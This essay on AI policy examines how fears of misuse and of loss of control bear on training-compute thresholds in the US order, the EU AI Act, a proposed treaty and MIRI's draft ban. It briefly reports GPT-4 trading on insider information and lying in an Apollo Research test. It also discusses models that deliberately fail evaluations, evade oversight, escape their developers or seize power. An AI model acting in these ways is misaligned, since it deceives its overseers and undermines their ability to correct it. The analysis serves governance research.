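# Misuse and loss of control as reasons for limiting AI training compute

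## What a training-compute ceiling is and how a reason becomes a number

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers of the largest models have increased it about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and their models have become more capable. The European Union now attaches legal duties to models above a certain amount of training compute, and several groups of researchers have proposed an international ban on training above a fixed amount.

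Supporters of such limits mainly fear misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system, such as a biological or cyber attack. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intent and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Many people hold both fears, but a limit has to be a number, and the two fears may not justify the same one.

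### Counting operations

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A slow car can cover the same distance as a fast one if it drives for longer, and slow chips can perform as many operations as fast ones if they run for longer.

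Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the NVIDIA A100 as an example. This chip, which AI developers used widely in the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one chip roughly ten thousand years, or ten thousand chips one year. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation would cost about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP and $7 million for 10^25, based on optimistic assumptions about rental costs and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

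People disagree about which compute to count. Developers first train a model in one very large run, called pre-training, and then adapt it with further training, called post-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because post-training usually took about 1% as much compute. The EU AI Act counts both, as well as the compute used to generate artificial training data. The 1% figure is now a poor guide to which compute matters. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, notes that post-training for step-by-step reasoning has become popular among leading models, and that developers publish too little about its compute to establish a trend.

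### Bans and tripwires

A ceiling is an amount of training compute above which a law or treaty prohibits training. A reporting threshold is an amount above which a developer must notify an authority, run tests or obtain approval, and may then go ahead. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, makes the same distinction between "strict" and "regulated" thresholds. Four of the eight proposals it compares give a figure, and their ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A proposal can include both kinds of limit, with training monitored between the reporting threshold and the ceiling.

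Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should work as an initial filter. It picks out models that deserve a closer look, and tests of their capabilities then determine which precautions their developers must take. Because compute is a crude measure of danger, they want the threshold to trigger light, reversible duties, so a company whose model is flagged by mistake would only have to do some paperwork and testing. They also hold that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds.

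A ceiling blocks a training run before anyone can test the model. If a harmless model would have needed more compute than the ceiling allows, nobody trains it or finds out that it was harmless. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks), accepts this drawback. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies a ban on the grounds that developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and "by then it might be too late".

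The argument for stopping before training is much stronger for loss of control than for misuse. Suppose a company finds in testing that its new model would help a terrorist make a pathogen. It can refuse to release the model, and if its security holds, the terrorist can't use it. But if the new model works against its developers and is good at hiding it, the tests may miss the problem, and the model is already running on the company's own machines.

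### Why compute, of all things

Regulators would rather measure danger directly, but they settle for compute because a developer can calculate it in advance from the model's design and the quantity of training data. Companies already do this to budget for runs that cost tens of millions of dollars. Outsiders can also check the total in principle. Cloud providers bill customers by the chip-hour, so a provider could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. A high threshold also exempts students and small firms, who can't afford enough compute to reach it.

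Compute roughly tracks capability, which is its most important and most contested property. Researchers have found that a model's average prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower error tends to bring greater ability at practical tasks, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk, whether from a malicious user or from a model with aims its developers did not intend. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that none of these links is tight. Abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and the danger from a given ability depends on who wants to abuse it and how well society can defend itself.

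Direct tests of capability track risk more closely than training compute does, but they require a finished model, their results shift with small changes in wording, and they cannot easily prove that a model lacks an ability. A company could also deliberately train a model to score poorly.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of confirming them. That may be enough for a reporting threshold, but a ceiling agreed between rival states would need much stronger verification.

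Some dangerous models fall below any plausible general limit. Specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the structure of proteins, need around a hundred times less training compute than general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters more. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the case of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to search for toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents.

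Capability can also grow after the counted training run has finished. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that current post-training methods improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Using more compute at inference, when the trained model is run, can also help. A user can let the model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute on each answer. Existing thresholds have no rule for this, though Ansari still regards them as a useful first screen. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that if dangerous abilities require a lot of extra inference, they may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors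 would be watching anyway.

### Thousands of chips to train, a few to run

To train a model, a developer feeds it an enormous body of data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This takes so much computation that thousands of chips must work in parallel to finish within months. The result is a file of parameters. Running the model doesn't change these parameters, so a user needs only enough memory to hold the file and enough processing power to produce one answer at a time.

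According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but run on a single cluster of only a few. The parameters of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. A company serving hundreds of millions of users needs huge data centres for inference, and over a model's lifetime inference can use more compute than training did. But a single attacker, or a single copy of a model that has escaped its developers, needs far less compute.

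Proposals for a ceiling concentrate on the training run because it is large and comparatively hard to hide. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch even small clusters to stop people running it. They also could not rely on deleting it. Ordinary training leaves copies of the parameters on many chips, along with saved intermediate versions, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A state might destroy every copy and have no way to convince its rivals that it had. If the developer has published the parameters, as with an open-weight model, anyone with a few suitable chips can run and modify the model.

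### Who does the harm, and what happens afterwards

In a case of misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm, so the people to restrain are those who would abuse it or the companies that might give them access. Loss of control can come from misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers intended, which even well-meaning developers can produce by accident. A limit meant to prevent loss of control therefore has to apply to the most capable developers, including governments, however good their intentions.

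*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how the two groups are connected. As training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A fixed budget also buys better performance (the performance effect), which keeps the biggest spenders ahead. New dangerous abilities should therefore appear first at the largest companies and spread to smaller actors later. The paper applies this reasoning to both bioweapon design and the evasion of human control.

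Loss of control may happen with the first developer to reach an ability, whereas misuse usually becomes a concern only when the ability spreads to someone more likely to do harm with it.

After most attacks, people are still in charge and can recover by treating the sick, repairing the networks and changing the rules. Pilz and colleagues see the gap between discovery and spread as time to prepare, because a company with a stronger model can use it to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where attackers may hold a lasting advantage, and an engineered pandemic could do damage that no society would recover from in any ordinary sense. Still, loss of control differs from misuse because people lose the ability to correct the mistake.

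The evidence for misuse also differs in kind from the evidence for loss of control. Testers can give a novice a model and see whether it helps with a laboratory protocol, and some AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help someone make biological or chemical weapons. For loss of control, researchers have observed only some of the behaviors involved. In a 2023 demonstration by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, GPT-4 carried out insider trading in a test scenario and then lied about it, without instructions to do either. An AI system that nobody can stop is still a prediction, so no one can look up how much compute it takes to train one.

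### A formula for comparing ceilings

A simple formula helps to show where these differences enter. It comes from none of the works cited here and is only a device for laying proposals side by side:

ceiling = D / (m × g^t)

D is the training compute at which the feared capability appears with today's methods. The safety margin m, which is at least 1, covers errors in D and later gains from post-training and inference. The yearly efficiency gain g is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability shrinks each year, and t is the number of years the ceiling must hold. If a capability appears at 10^26 FLOP today and the margin is 10, a ceiling that only has to hold today is 10^25 FLOP. A ceiling that must hold for years has to be lower, because developers will need less compute to reach the same capability by the final year.

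The formula treats g as constant, which is surely wrong in detail. It also assumes that some amount of compute cleanly separates safe models from dangerous ones, and there may be no such amount. But anyone who uses the formula to propose a ceiling has to say what they think about four separate things.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Estimates of g range from about 3 to about 60. The lower figure comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates that rate: a model that required 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips in 2022 would have required only about 1,000 in 2024. The upper figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a self-described quick analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025)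 gives a figure between the two, based on a direct comparison of models, which it describes as quite unreliable.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | Mostly pre-training | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, measured | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or about 60× (weighted mean) | about 2× to 30,000× across capability levels |
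| Scher, overall expectation | The following year | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Scher asks how quickly others can match a capability that somebody has already reached. Followers have an advantage because they know the capability is possible and can train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation). The older estimate excludes post-training, which accounts for much of the improvement since 2023.

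The data are also thin. Many leading companies do not disclose their training compute, so a trend line may rest on two or three models. A critic commented on Scher's post that the result depended on two notoriously inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the estimate fell from 60× to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the objection but still doubted the method. Newer models may also score higher partly because they were trained for the tests. MIRI, which also published this analysis, has an interest in a high g because it wants a very low ceiling. But Ho, whose paper supplied the figure of 3, now estimates about 10.

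A more basic doubt is about what causes the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older design it displaced. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, so the improvement was worth more at larger scale. If most progress is like this, a ceiling that stops training runs from growing would also lower g, and rates measured while training runs were growing quickly would overstate how fast the ceiling needs to fall. However, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, which is tiny by industry standards, and the paper extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude, so it would be rash to base a treaty on its results.

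Over two years, a g of 3 lowers the ceiling by a factor of 9, a g of 10 by a factor of 100, and a g of 60 by a factor of 3,600. The formula does not include cheaper hardware. Chips deliver about 1.3 times more computation per dollar each year, so more people can afford a given training run, but the run still takes the same number of operations.

### What each fear does to the terms

For misuse, evaluators can hope to measure D by finding the weakest model that gives a novice real help with a weapon and looking up its training compute. That figure may well be near or below the training compute of today's leading models. For loss of control, D is a guess. MIRI says nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or even a system that could automate AI research. Most people who worry about such systems think current models are not yet that capable, which suggests a higher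 D.

The margin, m, has the opposite effect. When people can measure D and recover from a mistake, a modest m is defensible. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about a factor of ten for future post-training gains. When D is a guess and a mistake is permanent, a cautious margin is much larger. But a ceiling set too low denies the world useful and harmless models, as MIRI acknowledges. How much larger m should be is a judgement about stakes that no experiment will settle.

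The time t includes the delay before a ceiling takes effect, because g applies then too. MIRI imagines a delay of one to two years for its agreement. After that, a ceiling against misuse must hold until defences are good enough, which could happen soon for software flaws but take a very long time for pathogens. A ceiling against loss of control must hold until researchers know how to build such systems safely, and nobody knows when that will be.

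Regulators can reduce the effect of a large t by revising the ceiling regularly, so that each version has to last only a year or so. But every downward revision brings more small companies and universities under the rule. Governments can also restrict the research that makes training more efficient, which pushes g towards 1. MIRI's proposal does this, although it obviously reduces scientific freedom.

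A training-compute ceiling depends on both the amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous and the safety margin set below that amount. A common view holds that misuse implies a low ceiling, aimed at non-state actors such as terrorist groups and criminal gangs, while loss of control implies a high one, aimed at the developers of the most capable systems. The reason given is that helping someone make a weapon takes a less capable model than escaping human control does. This is plausible, but it rests almost entirely on the first factor. If the dangerous amount of compute is a hundred times higher for loss of control, a safety margin a hundred times larger makes the two ceilings equal, and an even larger margin puts the ceiling for loss of control below the one for misuse.

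## Thresholds that trigger scrutiny in the US order, the EU AI Act and a proposed treaty

The United States was the first country to write a training-compute threshold into its rules. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, set two reporting thresholds, one a thousand times higher than the other. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it is still the clearest case of a government naming both misuse and loss of control and then having to choose specific compute thresholds.

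### Two numbers in one American order

The order, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was aimed at "dual-use foundation models". These have at least tens of billions of parameters, are trained on broad data, are useful in many contexts, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. The first two are cases of misuse, and the third is loss of control.

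The definition also covers models that someone could easily modify to perform such tasks, even if the developer has added safeguards. Paul Scharre, who annotated the order for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, explained that it includes these models because a few hundred dollars' worth of further training may be enough to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

A developer can't tell whether a model fits this definition until after training and testing it. The order therefore used compute as a stand-in until the Secretary of Commerce could settle on technical conditions. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but it was 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. Above either threshold, a company had to notify the government of its training plans, report how it protected the model's parameters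 from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Heim and Koessler point out that the order did not strictly require red-teaming or added security, although a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible.

The order did not explain how it arrived at 10^26. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model trained with that much compute as of July 2024. They distinguish thresholds set above, level with, and below the most capable existing models. The American threshold was above them, so it would apply to the next generation of models, whose abilities were hardest to predict. That is a sensible reason to require a report, but it has little to do with any one of the three dangers in the definition, since the same threshold covered a model that could help make a nerve agent and a model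 that could deceive its overseers.

### Why biology got a lower one

A threshold of 10^26 would have missed specialised biological models, which need around a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models. The largest one at the time had used about as much compute as GPT-3, a general language model from 2020. The 10^23 threshold was workable only because it applied to one kind of data. If it had applied to every kind of model, it would have covered several years' worth of ordinary language models.

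In the formula from the previous section, the biological threshold is lower mainly because D, the compute at which the feared capability appears, is lower for a specialised tool. A hundredfold difference in D would bring the threshold down from 10^26 to 10^24. The remaining factor of ten, which brings it to 10^23, looks like a bigger safety margin, though it may just be a round number. Some existing models were already above the biological threshold, but all were below the general one.

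So the order supports the claim that fear of misuse calls for a low threshold, but only for one kind of misuse and one kind of model. A terrorist asking a general chatbot for help with a pathogen is also misuse, and the order's threshold for chatbots was 10^26. The low threshold also fits poorly with the order's own definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires broad training data and usefulness in a wide range of contexts. A model trained only on protein sequences hardly meets either condition, yet the interim reporting rule covered it.

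Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimates that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters, took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train, six times the US order's threshold for biological models. BioMap, a Chinese biotechnology company, and Tsinghua University trained it on 768 A100 chips between January and June 2023. It outperformed smaller models on most of the tests its developers tried and showed promise at designing new protein sequences that fold into valid shapes. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) made its parameters public with their paper *xTrimoPGLM*. An American reporting rule would have done little about this model, since a Chinese group had finished training it four months before Biden signed the order.

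More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Epoch AI found that training compute for biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years. At that rate, most of the dozen would have successors above the threshold within about a year. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, probably crossed it. Biohub's *ESM3* describes the model as about ten times larger than its predecessor, ESM2, and the largest version of ESM2 had used only a few times less compute than xTrimoPGLM-100B.

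The US order's biological threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, which left a gap. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, used more than 10^23 operations and learned from several biological databases, but most of its training data was text, so the threshold probably did not apply to it. Epoch AI notes that a developer could include far more biological data. A general model trained with 10^25 operations typically learns from around ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text. All the roughly seven billion protein sequences in public databases could be added and still make up a minority of the training data. Such a model might match or beat a specialised one at biology without triggering either the biological threshold or the general one.

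Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold for biology makes sense. A threshold is useful only if more compute reliably brings more danger, and researchers have little evidence about this relationship in biological tools. The threshold also has to leave a manageable number of developers to supervise, but many laboratories can afford 10^23 operations. Epoch AI is more confident about protein language models, which have improved greatly as they have grown. Both may be right, because protein language models are only one type of biological tool, and programs built for a narrow task may behave differently.

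### The American position in 2026

The order's numbers never became a permanent rule. The Commerce Department proposed one in September 2024, but Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, before the department had finalized the rule. Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) then required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

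Federal policy now depends mostly on cooperation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June fact sheet on Executive Order 14409, describes a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to certain advanced models. The fact sheet rules out using the order to require a licence or clearance to develop or release a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer on the order, describes an apparent shift since Biden's order from AI safety, which includes giving systems human values, to AI security, which includes protecting them from cyber attack.

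If that reading is correct, the federal government has dropped its compute thresholds and narrowed its reasons for scrutiny, playing down loss of control more than misuse. The 10^26 threshold survives in California, where the legislature put it into Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and then into a narrower transparency law that he signed in 2025.

### One European number for several risks

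The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

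A company can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model after looking at other features, such as its number of users or the quality of its training data. The threshold is therefore close to the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend.

Recital 110 of the Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede the legal articles, mentions intentional misuse and unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". It lists weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also covers major accidents, harm to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content. These dangers are too varied to all begin at a single amount of compute.

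The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns this long list into a working one. It is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks for every model above the threshold:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
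- harmful manipulation of people

The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For each risk, companies set severity levels, based mainly on what the model can do, and say in advance which levels they would accept. The EU thus uses a single compute threshold to decide which models to examine, and a separate test for each risk.

A single compute threshold can serve concerns about both misuse and loss of control until it has to change. The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold as technology develops, but the two concerns call for opposite changes. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, in which case the threshold should rise as the leading developers use more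 compute. That suits someone who fears loss of control and expects it to come from the newest systems. Someone who fears misuse is concerned with a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through the production of a virus. As training becomes more efficient, models can reach that ability with less compute, so the threshold would have to fall to keep covering them.

Heim and Koessler also suggest that a threshold could go up if the models above it turn out to be harmless, or if cheaper computing pushes too many small firms over it. It could stay low if society is slow to adapt to what the models can do.

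If the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations stays fixed, it will fall further below the frontier each year and cover a growing number of ordinary models. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed it level with the leading models, and only a handful had crossed it. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they are now nearly forty times bigger. Covering more ordinary models helps more against misuse than against loss of control, although the Act's definition refers to the most advanced models.

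### A treaty that leaves the decision to auditors

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would go much further than a reporting rule but stop short of an outright ban. A developer could train above the threshold only under continuing audits, and would have to stop if the results were bad enough. Scholefield and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival.

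The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues sets no compute threshold. Other proposals in their review use thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues leave the choice to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would also decide how to count compute and could add other measures. The treaty would ideally cover civilian and military models, and the United States and China would both have to join for it to work. Some earlier proposals exempt a joint international laboratory, but this one has no exemptions.

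Once a model passed the threshold, an institute or another public body would examine it at intervals during development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management. The institutes would have to be convinced that the model posed no unacceptable risk "whether due to loss of control, other malfunction risks, or malicious use". If they decided that the risk was unacceptable, the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused.

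Using the threshold to trigger audits avoids having to choose between misuse and loss of control when setting it. The threshold can be set at whichever figure is lower, because a model audited unnecessarily can pass and proceed. But this costs more than the scrutiny under Biden's order, since repeated inspections of a model's internals are expensive for both developers and the institutes. A threshold of 10^21 FLOP would also require more inspections than any inspectorate could carry out.

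The choice also matters in the audit, because auditors need to know how much evidence is enough. For misuse, one can at least imagine a convincing experiment. Scholefield and colleagues report that the researcher Luca Righetti suggested a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. He argues that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless. Answering biology exam questions, for example, does not show that a model can help someone make a weapon.

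That reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a deceptive model might fail a test on purpose. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose work Scholefield and colleagues also review, would put the burden of proof on the developer. Ideally, a company would have to show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, though they concede that nobody can do this yet. The UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

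If the institutes took the words "should be convinced" literally and applied them to loss of control, no developer could meet the standard today. Work on every model above the threshold would have to pause, so the threshold would act as a ceiling. If the institutes accepted ordinary test results instead, they might catch a model that helps terrorists but miss one that hides its aims. The treaty text allows both readings, and the choice between them would matter more than any likely disagreement over where to set the threshold.

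Pausing development is also a blunt response to misuse, since a developer can instead finish a dangerous model and not release it. But a pause is the only remedy the treaty prescribes for an unacceptable risk.

Much would depend on the auditors. Institutes would need to accept one another's results, because a government may not let foreigners inspect its most sensitive models. China has no official institute, though researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that together do similar work. Scholefield and colleagues expect further research to settle many technical details, but it can't settle how much weight American and Chinese auditors should give to an escape that has never happened. A treaty would probably need separate standards of proof for misuse and loss of control, and negotiators would then have to argue over how to judge each risk, which a shared threshold had let them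 put off.

### Numbers without a stated harm

In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California argue that American policy went wrong earlier, by never settling which harm its compute thresholds were meant to prevent. By the "LLM mirage" they mean the belief that threats to national security grow in proportion to the compute used to train large language models. Officials talked about weapons and cyber attacks, but they regulated compute because they could count it. Gupta and Reddie argue that, without a working definition of the harm, compute gradually became the objective.

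Gupta and Reddie take their main example from export controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting foreign access to advanced chips and to the parameters of models trained with large amounts of compute. Four months later, under a new president, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule, citing the burden on American companies and the damage to diplomatic relations. In December the administration allowed sales of NVIDIA's powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie object that no one had to show that the danger had passed, because it had never been precisely defined.

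They also argue that the controls miss the AI systems most likely to be used as weapons. Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, on small computers roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is designed for training software to identify radar and missile equipment on American and allied warships. No plausible threshold for general models would cover Ukraine's models or software trained on Zhousidun.

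Gupta and Reddie would first define the harm. They consider a system weaponised if someone deliberately uses it to cause harm or gain a decisive advantage in conflict, or if it is immediately capable of either. Government testers would then measure what different combinations of data, methods and chips can achieve. In a chemistry test, for example, a model would have to propose a workable way to make a toxic substance, because describing a nerve agent shows only that the model's training data covered the subject. If testers found that a dangerous task was possible on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds.

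Part of this criticism is unfair to Biden's order, which named the harms in some detail and set only provisional numbers. But the order did not explain how 10^26 operations related to those harms. Gupta and Reddie cite its concerns about weapons and cyber attacks but leave out its third example, the evasion of human control. Their own definition, which is built around weapons, also barely covers it. Their remedy is harder to apply to loss of control, too. Testers can watch a model try to write a working cyber attack, but there is no agreed test for whether people could still stop a system more capable than any that exists. And a reporting rule for general-purpose models was never meant to stop the small military models that armies build for their own use.

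Heim and Koessler had already answered a similar criticism from the researcher Sara Hooker in 2024. They replied that a compute threshold is only a filter for closer scrutiny, that other laws can deal with dangerous small systems, and that most rules for AI should not depend on compute. Regulators use crude filters elsewhere. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a large audience doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

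Using a compute threshold only to trigger scrutiny is a good answer to the objection that large models may be harmless, because regulators will clear the harmless ones after a closer look. It helps less with small models that turn out to be dangerous, since they fall below the threshold and the other laws meant to cover them may not exist. Regulators also still have to name the harm they want to prevent. Heim and Koessler list five questions for policymakers, of which the first is which risks to counter and the fourth is where to set the threshold.

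Heim and Koessler agree with Gupta and Reddie that capability tests should decide what a developer must do, and that some compute thresholds should remain. They disagree about the order. Heim and Koessler would set a rough number now and learn from the models that exceed it, while Gupta and Reddie want measurements first. Starting with a rough number seems reasonable for a reporting threshold, because mistakes do little harm. A government that bans training above a threshold can't learn this way, so it has to specify the harm it wants to prevent before it can defend the number.

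## The MIRI draft agreement and its ceiling below today's models

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft international agreement that would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. The only danger its preamble mentions is the death of everyone on Earth. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its drafters, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

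The MIRI draft agreement sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on training compute, a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for extra scrutiny and a hundredth of the general threshold in Biden's order. Dozens of models already in use exceeded it in training. The low ceiling contradicts the common view that people who fear loss of control should want a high one.

### Banned, monitored and left alone

| Activity | Rule |
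|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Post-training with more than 10^23 FLOP, including further training of existing models | Banned |
| Running existing models | Allowed |

Before a monitored run starts, the developer must give the coalition's technical body access to its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities, and it can authorise exceptions, even above the ceiling, for activities such as safety testing, self-driving cars and medical technology.

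Because better methods would let developers do more with the same compute, the agreement also restricts research. The restrictions cover research on more capable or efficient ways to train general-purpose systems, training spread across scattered computers, and better AI chips. States would have to stop people from doing, teaching, or publishing prohibited research. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

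Under the draft agreement, an unauthorised run above the ceiling counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Other states could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on the hardware. This presumption is harsh, but it makes sense if the concern is accidents, because a developer can build an uncontrollable system without meaning to.

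### Below DeepSeek-R1

Scher and colleagues accept that people could use advanced AI to make new biological weapons, attack computer networks or run a police state, but they think humanity could probably survive these harms. They are more afraid of a system that could take power from people permanently, because they think this would plausibly end in extinction. They consider a halt the only acceptable response to that risk.

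Their pessimism comes partly from how developers make AI systems. Training sets a model's parameters automatically, and nobody can give the model a goal by editing them. Companies have also failed at easier problems, such as preventing users from getting around a model's safeguards with prompts. Scher and colleagues expect the harder problems to appear only when systems are so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

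That worry is about future systems, but the ceiling is below existing ones. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. About 30 models had passed 10^25, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's 2026 summary of the agreement. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars, a small sum for leading companies.

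MIRI says in explaining the thresholds that it does not believe today's leading models are dangerous in the relevant sense. Its draft agreement would therefore ban training models like those it considers acceptable to keep using. Scher and colleagues point out that arms-control treaties have often set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads. The comparison is imperfect because those treaties removed the excess weapons, while MIRI's agreement would leave the larger models in service.

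### Four reasons for a low ceiling

MIRI starts from the premise that no one knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or a system that could automate AI research. Scaling laws help little because they predict a model's error, and it is notoriously hard to forecast from that what the model can do in the world. They also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

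MIRI calls its ceiling a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available when the agreement begins. The monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP involves a second gamble that, if people continue banned research in secret, they won't discover methods good enough to train a superintelligence with that much compute.

The next reason is that a mistake could be irreversible. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard, and it suspects that the cliff may be close. It cites AI companies' warnings about biological and chemical weapons, along with anecdotal evidence that AI is speeding up the companies' work. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even if such a system always obeyed its users, it would be a problem for the agreement because it could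 find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware.

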